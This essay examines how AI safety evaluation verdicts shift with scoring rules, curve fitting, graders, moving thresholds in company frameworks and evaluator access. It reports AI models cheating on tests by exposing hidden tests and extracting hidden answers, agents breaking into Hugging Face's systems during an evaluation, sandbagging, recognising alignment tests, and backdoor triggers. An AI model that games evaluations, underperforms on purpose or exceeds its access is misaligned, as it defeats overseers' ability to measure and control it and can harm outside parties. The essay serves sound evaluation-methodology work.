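An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous if retries are cheap, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success where possible. If an attack works once in twenty attempts and each attempt costs $100, a success costs about $2,000 on average. Whether that is reassuring depends on the attacker's budget and whether failed attempts would expose them.

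Better prompting needs some care, because an assessor can overfit the prompts to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tuning prompts on separate tasks. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result. An assessor with twenty tasks might then keep only five for the final test, which would raise the dangerous system's chance of passing from 0.6% to 18.8% under the earlier 20% rule. Overfitted prompts inflate the score and so lead to false fails, so with this few tasks, too small a final test may be the greater danger.

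### Reporting two results

A fair objection to tailoring elicitation to each model is that it makes results incomparable. If an assessor spends a week tuning the harness for last year's model and a month on this year's, a higher score may come from the extra three weeks of tuning. A single standard harness avoids this problem and costs less. OpenAI says that building the best harness for every task and system is currently impractical.

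The assessor can deal with most of this by reporting a result from a standard harness alongside the strongest one obtained. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled. It defends the Standard harness partly by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a sensible reason for a research benchmark, but an attacker would use whatever features the provider offers. A safety certification should therefore base its verdict on the strongest result and use the standard result to show the trend.

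McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance over a wide range of token budgets and comparing models at the same budget. One series of runs then lets a reader compare two models at 10 million tokens and also see what each could do with 100 million. Runs at the largest budgets are expensive, and AISI is working on ways to predict their results from runs with smaller budgets.

"Strongest" means only the strongest that this assessor found. Reports should state how much effort went into elicitation and whether the score was still rising when that effort ended. When a better harness appears, the assessor should use it to retest older models that are still available, because an earlier pass may no longer reflect what users can do with them.

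## Can the scoring rule or the statistics be changed afterwards?

Scoring happens after the system has finished, so an assessor who has kept the transcripts, which record what the system wrote and did during the test, can score every past result again under a new rule. Old and new results are then comparable without new runs. A change to the tasks or the harness, by contrast, calls for backfill, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the older system.

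Which records the assessor needs to keep depends on what might change. A list of which attempts succeeded is enough to apply a new statistical formula. For example, METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and Nguyen and Fithian used the data to recompute the time horizons of 26 AI systems with their own formulas. Regrading an attempt requires the system's output. Applying a new rule about cheating requires the whole transcript, because a correct answer looks the same whether the system worked it out or found it in a hidden file.

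### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) ran into the problem of cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

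| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If the danger threshold were 24 hours, Sol would pass under METR's standard rule and fail under the other two. The rule also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

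Each scoring rule depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would have failed, and counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded. Even discarding the attempts assumes that they would have gone like the ones that remain. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

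Rescoring can't show which assumption is right, because the transcripts contain only what Sol did. To find out, an assessor has to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often models cheat.

Until someone does that, a cautious assessor can treat the estimate that counts cheating as failure as a lower bound and the estimate that counts it as success as an upper bound. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the verdict doesn't depend on the rule. If they aren't, the standard rule could produce a false pass, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for that task. A safety certification should then rely on the upper bound, even though some harmless models that cheat a lot will fail.

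METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests largely on evidence other than the time horizon.

The estimate for GPT-5.4 is also either about 13 hours or about 6 hours, depending on how the assessor treats cheating. OpenAI recommends that reports state which successes the assessor disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

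No standard correction could convert scores from one scoring rule to another, because models cheat at very different rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the startup Gray Swan, the cheating rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On those scenarios, a new rule would hardly affect Astra's score but could change Flash's a lot.

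### The curve and the mistake in it

Once METR has settled which attempts succeeded, it fits the curve described earlier. In terms of the time horizon itself, the curve is

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*s*,

where *p* and *t* are again the chance of success and the human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *s* is a slope that measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are four to one, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*s*).

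METR chooses *h* and *s* for each model to make the observed results as likely as possible, which means maximising

*F* = Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)].

The sum runs over the tasks, *S* is the fraction of successful attempts at a task, and *w* is a weight that reduces the influence of large groups of similar tasks. Until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximised 10*F* − *s*² instead. The extra term penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

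Flattening a curve moves its ends more than the part where most of the data lie. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's time horizon, so a flattened curve stays near the data for those tasks and falls to 50% at too long a task length. The mistake had therefore raised strong models' 50% time horizons. It had lowered those of weak models, because most tasks are longer than their time horizons. Correcting it cut recent models' figures by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

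A model with a time horizon of nine hours before the correction could have one of 7.2 hours after it, and would then pass a test that requires a horizon below eight hours. But the penalty had generally lowered 80% time horizons, so the correction raised them. If a regulator had set its threshold at 80% reliability, the same correction would have made the test harder to pass.

### Why the strongest model is the most sensitive

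In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured, at about 12 hours. The suite had few tasks that long and none over 30 hours, so the estimate of where Opus 4.6's success rate fell to one half depended on extending the curve from shorter tasks.

METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and a success rate of about 75% on two-hour tasks. A curve with a slope of 1 through the same point reaches 50% at six hours instead of 12. For a model with a one-hour time horizon, the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than an hour, so a wrong slope would quickly show up as a poor fit to the results.

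Failures on very easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's 50% time horizon. With a slope of 1, the curve predicts that a model with a 12-hour time horizon will fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts about one failure in 50. A few failures on easy tasks push the fit towards the shallower slope and a longer 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. If a safety test required a 50% time horizon below ten hours, Opus 4.6 would fail it partly because it had failed some easy tasks.

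METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Some allowed a small chance of failure even on the easiest tasks, and one used a single slope for all models. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% reliability and 2 at 80%. Estimates for most other models varied less.

The human times leave further room for choice. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Tasks that appear longest are probably overestimates on average, which inflates the strongest models' time horizons. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise to the times, measured the effect and extrapolated back to no noise. The table shows some of the results for Opus 4.6, with "about" marking figures worked out from METR's percentages:

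| Analysis | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| METR's curve, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| The same adjustment, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon. Another reasonable refinement has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%.

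### Changing the grader

Scores can also change when a different person or model applies the same written rule. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers then check the flagged attempts and decide how to score them. The reviewers may never see unflagged attempts, so a new flagging model can change the result even if the reviewers stay the same.

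Grading can also change while the grading model stays the same. In one METR experiment, a model reviewed the actions of AI agents to flag agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. According to METR, its accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent's model. An unchanged grader may therefore miss more as the systems it checks improve.

Replacing human graders with models is riskier when grading takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 tests. This is only indirect evidence about safety grading, because deciding whether a chatbot explained how to make a poison is usually easier than judging an argument. METR has also found that AI systems' measured performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Switching from the automatic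 check to a more thorough review would therefore lower the scores, making a test of dangerous capability easier to pass unless the pass mark changed too.

Before switching graders, the assessor should have both the old and new graders score the same transcripts. A high rate of agreement is not enough, because the score can still change. Suppose human graders count 240 successes in 1,000 attempts, and a grading model misses 50 of them but otherwise agrees. The two agree on 95% of attempts, yet the score falls from 24% to 19%, and the system now passes a test with a 20% limit. If the model had missed 25 successes and wrongly added 25, agreement would still be 95% but the score would have stayed at 24%.

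Agreement is even less informative when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, a grader that calls every answer safe is right 99% of the time. The assessor needs to know what share of the unsafe answers the new grader misses. To be 95% confident that this share is below 5%, the assessor would need to test the grader on at least 59 answers known to be unsafe and find that it misses none. A random sample would have to contain about 5,900 answers to yield that many, so deliberately collecting known unsafe answers takes less work.

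The shared transcripts should come from several companies' models, including the newest, because a grader may make more mistakes on some models than on others. Two people should also grade a sample independently to measure how often human graders agree with each other, since a new grader is unlikely to agree with them more often than that. If the new grader does well enough, the assessor can use it to regrade the old transcripts, so that any remaining bias affects old and new results similarly.

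### Corrections and choices

METR's penalty term was a mistake, but none of the analyses of Opus 4.6 in the table is plainly wrong. With an eight-hour threshold, Opus 4.6 fails on the first two and passes on the two that adjust for noise. An assessor who picked an analysis after seeing these results could defend either verdict, which makes false passes more likely. If three analyses each wrongly pass a dangerous system 5% of the time, an assessor who reports whichever one passes it will wrongly pass it up to 15% of the time.

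An assessor can recognise some errors without knowing whom they help, such as software departing from the required method or a grader marking a correct answer wrong. The correction should then apply to every past result, including those where it is unwelcome. Correcting only the results that developers complain about would miss false passes, because a developer has no reason to complain about one.

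The assessor should choose between reasonable methods before seeing the results. If it later wants a better curve, it can compare how well each option predicts results left out of the fit. METR did this by leaving out one group of similar tasks at a time, and a single slope for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Better prediction is a good reason to switch, and it doesn't depend on who passes. It is weaker evidence about the longest time horizons, because the suite has no results that can test predictions for tasks longer than 30 hours.

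An assessor can decide beforehand on a general definition of cheating, such as METR's, on how cheating affects the score and on who judges new cases. Specific rules can't cover tricks that nobody has imagined, and few people would have thought to ban intermediate submissions whose code exposes hidden tests. The reviewers can apply the general definition to an unfamiliar trick without knowing which model used it or what the verdict would be. The assessor should then search the stored transcripts of earlier models equally hard for the same trick, because when cheating counts as failing the task, a closer search of one model's transcripts lowers its score and helps it pass the safety evaluation.

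Some attempts will remain disputable, such as those that use an unexpected shortcut a real attacker would also use. The assessor can score these attempts both ways and pass the system only if it stays below the threshold either way.

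## When does moving a threshold change what a pass means?

People who work on AI safety use the word "threshold" for three things. It can mean a cut-off score on one test, such as success in at most 20% of attempts. It can mean a capability level described in words, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. It can also mean what a developer must do once a system reaches that level, such as strengthen security or halt training. A company can change any of these without changing the others, and a report that a system "did not reach the threshold" will be worded the same as before.

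Raising a cut-off lets systems pass that used to fail, and the earlier calculations show how quickly false passes can increase. Rewording the level changes the claim, so the same test results can support a different verdict. Weakening the promised safeguards doesn't change any verdict, but a regulator may accept this year's pass partly because the company has promised to stop if next year's model fails. If the company withdraws that promise, the pass is still true but the regulator has less protection.

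When a threshold is defined in words, a high test score doesn't necessarily mean that a system has reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking test in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI defines its High level in words, so neither score is enough to establish whether a model has reached it. The company chose to plan as though each new model could reach High.

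### Converting a cut-off

A threshold sometimes has to change for a pass to keep its meaning. With the regulator's danger threshold at 180 minutes, GPT-5 went from a pass to a fail when METR revised its task suite. Under the earlier six-model conversion, 180 minutes on the old scale is about 229 on the new one. With the threshold at 229, GPT-5 passes again with 214 minutes on the new suite, while Claude Opus 4.5 fails on both suites. Leaving the threshold at 180 would have tightened the test, although an outsider might see the increase to 229 as loosening it.

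This conversion is right only if the old number got its meaning from the old scale, for instance because experts had judged that models scoring around 180 were dangerous. If the regulator is instead concerned about work that takes a person three hours, and the new suite measures that more accurately, the limit should stay at 180 and GPT-5's earlier pass was a mistake. If an assessor doesn't record why it chose a number, its successors can't tell which case applies. The conversion is also rough, and GPT-5 is only 15 minutes under the new limit, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

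A cut-off may need to fall instead. METR's statistical correction of March 2026 lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, so an eight-hour limit based on those models' earlier estimates might have to drop to 6.4 hours.

The problem also arises between companies. On November 30, 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), companies would measure progress towards them partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The formula is

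perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better models have lower perplexity, so a model would cross a capability limit by falling below it.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that Σ log *p* is −500 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model has a perplexity of e², or 7.4. If the other's splits it into 200, its model has a perplexity of 12.2. If the limit is 10, only the first model has crossed it.

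If both companies use the same passage, they can remove that difference exactly by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. There is no such fix for Pachocki's other caveat, that perplexity doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without getting any closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

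### What the companies have moved

Developers publish the levels defined in words, and the promises attached to them, in their frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a change log going back to the first version, from September 2023. The table lists important revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Revision | What moved | Nearby model | Reason given |
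|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reaching an autonomy threshold now prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Capabilities at that level don't need those safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Four risk levels become two | A day before o3 and o4-mini | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Eight days before Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard | Theft by those insiders hardly affects the risk |
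| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new threshold covers harmful manipulation | Two months before Gemini 3 Pro | People might misuse models to change beliefs in high-stakes settings |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The pledge to pause depends on what rivals do | The same month as Claude Opus 4.6 | A pause by one careful company could make the world less safe |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The level for novel chemical and biological weapons gets new wording | Two weeks before the verdict on Claude Mythos 5 | The new wording tracks the threat better |
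| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI announces changes to its framework | Two weeks before it called GPT-6 Astra Critical | More capable models need a broader approach |

Google DeepMind's revision is the simplest to interpret. A new threshold widens the claim "no threshold reached", which now covers one more danger than it did in older reports.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision also changed how long a pass had to last. The first policy called for a margin between a passing model and the dangerous level, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms). Anthropic dropped the figure because it could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the margin. The revision also raised the maximum interval between rounds of testing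 from three months to six, which Anthropic justified by saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. A pass under the new policy therefore gave less assurance about later models, though the tests behind it may have been better.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the clearest case of a promise that narrowed while the verdict remained true. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and this commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for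 safety, and Anthropic must then at least match them.

Both situations concern models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections but makes no equivalent commitment to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it recently delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. A regulator can welcome that delay but can't rely on Anthropic to make the same decision again.

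### New words for the same danger

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

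In its system card of June 9, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic had reworded CB-2 two weeks earlier. When it first added a higher weapons level, in March 2025, it described a model that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The present definition requires a model to substitute for a specialist, which is more than giving uplift and makes the level harder to reach. But the team it describes can be much smaller than a state programme, which makes the level easier to reach. The wording alone doesn't show which effect is larger, and this matters for a model like Mythos 5 that can give significant uplift.

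The level for automated AI research has changed even more. In March 2025 Anthropic had one level for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, plausibly because of automation. In February 2026, "below the threshold" meant that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job, but a model that can do that job could now fall below the threshold too. A separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work covers some of the gap.

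Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as doubling the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet the threshold. In April Anthropic clarified that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise be. Suppose yearly growth would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold growth make ninefold, but the model is still below the threshold because overall progress has stayed constant.

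Anthropic argues that the level should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This definition is coherent, but Anthropic has now clarified the level twice in a row by choosing the reading under which fewer models reach it.

### The same word, different duties

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in April 2025 but kept the names High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels had no practical use, since everyone accepted the release of Medium models, but argues that they helped people think about how capabilities were growing. A model that is barely Medium and one that is nearly High now get the same verdict. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate the work, when AI might greatly help human hackers well before that.

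The 2025 revision also narrowed what a pass covers. OpenAI now sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that they can be measured. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, less understood risks, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), go into "research categories". A report that a model stayed below every threshold therefore doesn't cover those risks.

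OpenAI has changed what a "Critical" rating requires. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* interprets the 2023 version as saying that a company should stop training a Critical model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. However, the old rule wouldn't necessarily have stopped Astra, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* applied its limits to the risk that remained after safeguards.

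Duties can also grow without any change to the framework. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and began closer monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It said it would "evolve" its framework to match. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023.

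In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added a requirement that models pass a safety review before each new stage of training or deployment. As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework. In practice, calling a model Critical now brings more protection than it did in the spring, but the duties are scattered across blog posts, and OpenAI could withdraw them just as informally.

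### When tests can't rule the danger out

Many capability tests are deliberately easier than the dangerous work they stand for. A model that can't finish a few hours of well-specified research work surely can't replace a researcher, so a low score is enough to rule out that capability. Once models succeed at nearly all the tasks, the scores can't distinguish a model that could replace a researcher from one that couldn't, because both would score near the top. Evaluators then need other evidence to decide.

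Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, published in February 2026, reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for the entry-level research threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff, in which none of the 16 participants thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. On February 10, the company wrote that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

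The survey is evidence, because people who use a model every day notice failures that short tests miss. But even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of staff, their answers would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff thinking the opposite. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't show that the majority is right. Colleagues at one company share the same tools and much of the same experience, so they may make the same mistakes, and they have an interest in the outcome.

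A verdict based on judgement also depends on the burden of proof. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has reached a level at 30%. The model passes if the company needs good evidence that the level has been reached, but fails if the company must rule the level out. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the level. OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical, and it tightened Astra's monitoring more than three weeks before deciding that the model had reached that level.

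Anthropic passed Opus 4.6 but also published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model had failed. This is sensible when nobody can be sure of the verdict, because the report makes a wrong pass less harmful.

An assessor can make judgements more comparable by asking the same people the same question about last year's model and this year's. The assessor can also collect their answers separately, before anyone discusses a verdict, and later check them against what the model did. Staff changes matter more for these judgements than for automatic tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the assessors did change, the verdict could change even if the wording stayed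 the same.

### Following the evidence or making room for the next model

The companies argue that their first thresholds were guesses and should change as they learn more. Anthropic's autonomy threshold supports this argument, since the company set it partly to have some trigger in place while it worked out what the threats were. The sixfold margin also supports it, because a promise that nobody knows how to keep gives little protection. Anthropic has also added levels, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to loosen its rules.

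Critics reply that thresholds tend to loosen when models get near them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 51% overall and 28% on risk analysis, which covers thresholds.

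All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and many companies write only that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause. The study assesses companies' written policies, not their conduct, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Low scores are still a problem for anyone relying on a pass, because a company can reinterpret a vague threshold without editing the text.

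Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A relative standard can drift. If two companies take turns allowing themselves 10% more risk than the other, the risk nearly doubles after seven steps. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but requires it to stay more protective than the industry norm. That requirement would slow the drift but not stop it if the norm kept weakening.

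The suspicious-looking dates in the table are weak evidence, because any policy revision by a company that releases a model every two months will fall within a month of a release. The direction of the changes isn't decisive either. If the first thresholds were deliberately cautious, a company learning honestly would mostly loosen them.

The reason for a change is more informative. Anthropic relaxed the autonomy threshold because it concluded that the capability was less dangerous than it had feared, and later evidence can show whether that was right. Anthropic made its pledge to pause conditional because of what competitors might do. That argument may well be correct, since the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. But it doesn't imply that the models are less dangerous, so the principle that thresholds should follow the evidence doesn't justify this change.

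To tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because the move was convenient, outsiders need the old and new wording side by side, the reason for the change, and the date the company first saw test results for its next model. Anthropic provides much of this. Its policy requires it to record every change, and it publishes marked-up comparisons for most recent versions, though its website lists none for version 3.0, the most far-reaching rewrite.

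The most useful addition would be for a company that rewords a level to judge its latest models and the next one under both versions, and publish the results. If Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 under both the wording Anthropic replaced in May and the new wording, the timing of the change would be harmless. If it stayed below only under the new wording, Anthropic would have to defend the revision as a decision about that model.

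## Does a pass depend on who tested and with what access?

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, about a month later, a newer checkpoint of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the institute had received only the earlier checkpoint, it would have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the attack, although Anthropic had a version that could.

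Besides the model version, a developer can grant or refuse testers access to versions without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, its internals, and information about its training data. It can also grant or refuse them time and permission to publish. Each of these can change between two certifications while the tasks, harness, scoring and threshold stay the same.

### What each kind of access can reveal

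An early snapshot of a model can be weaker than the released product, so a pass on the snapshot doesn't carry over to the release. Testing only the final version, however, can miss earlier failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst failures may happen inside the company long before release, for instance if a model tampers with its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to do embedded evaluation, but a tester who arrives a week before launch still can't observe what a model did months earlier.

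A tester who has access only to the public version of a model can mistake a refusal for inability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model tested only with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do but not whether the safeguards can be bypassed, so the assessor needs access to both versions.

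Reasoning traces can show that a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that access to these traces let assessors identify sandbagging or scheming they might otherwise have missed. GPT-5.5's reasoning, for example, showed signs that it recognised Apollo's alignment test. A tester who saw only its answers would have recorded good behaviour and missed those signs.

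An assessor who can examine a model's internals has some chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches on harmful behaviour. These internals include the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while handling a request. An assessor without this access can only try phrases. If the trigger is three particular words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, so a million random attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Charnock and colleagues report that "black-box" methods, which use only inputs and outputs, have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

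METR relied only on simple checks and Anthropic's statements when it investigated whether Claude Opus 4.6 had been trained on public tasks. An assessor with access to the training data could have searched it for the tasks and their solutions.

Evaluators with too little time mostly miss capabilities that need good elicitation. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed runs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. During a longer test, though, the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version differs from the released one.

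An assessor without the right to publish may find a failure that readers never hear about. Suppose a system is dangerous, and four assessors each have an independent 50% chance of detecting this. If all of them publish, readers see at least one warning 94% of the time. If the developer blocks every unfavourable report, readers never see a warning, and 94% of the time they see at least one clean report.

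### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They believe these levels match the EU code's three standards of "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

| Level | What the assessor gets | Main cost or risk | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, with basic facts such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Little risk to the developer, but low confidence in the result | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
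| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probability of each output token, and the ability to train the model further on the assessor's own data; details of the company's test methods and filters | Assessors could work out secret features of the model's design | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals and direct testing of the filters; full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | The greatest risk that someone copies the model or leaks ways to attack it | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

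Token probabilities are one example of what an assessor gains by moving from AL1 to AL2. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous reply. An assessor with black-box access needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once, while an assessor with token probabilities can calculate the chance of the reply from a single run.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published literature and discussions with experts, and didn't measure how many more failures each level uncovers. Real arrangements also mix the levels. An assessor may read a company's training records in detail but only be able to query its models, which is roughly AL3 for information and AL1 for model access. A single level would hide this difference, so a report should describe each kind of access separately.

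### How access has changed

In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI answered that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates. The institute's late 2025 AI Safety Index recorded these arrangements, mostly from the companies' own answers. The time given for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

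| Developer and model | Deepest access recorded | Longest access | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snapshots from before release | A week or less | Evaluators could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without filters or safety training | Two to three weeks | OpenAI had to approve reports on pre-release tests, but not independent tests of the released model |
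| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries with filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff rated the outputs and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | A version without filters or safety training | Over five weeks | Evaluators could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without filters or safety training | Not stated | Evaluators could publish freely after release |

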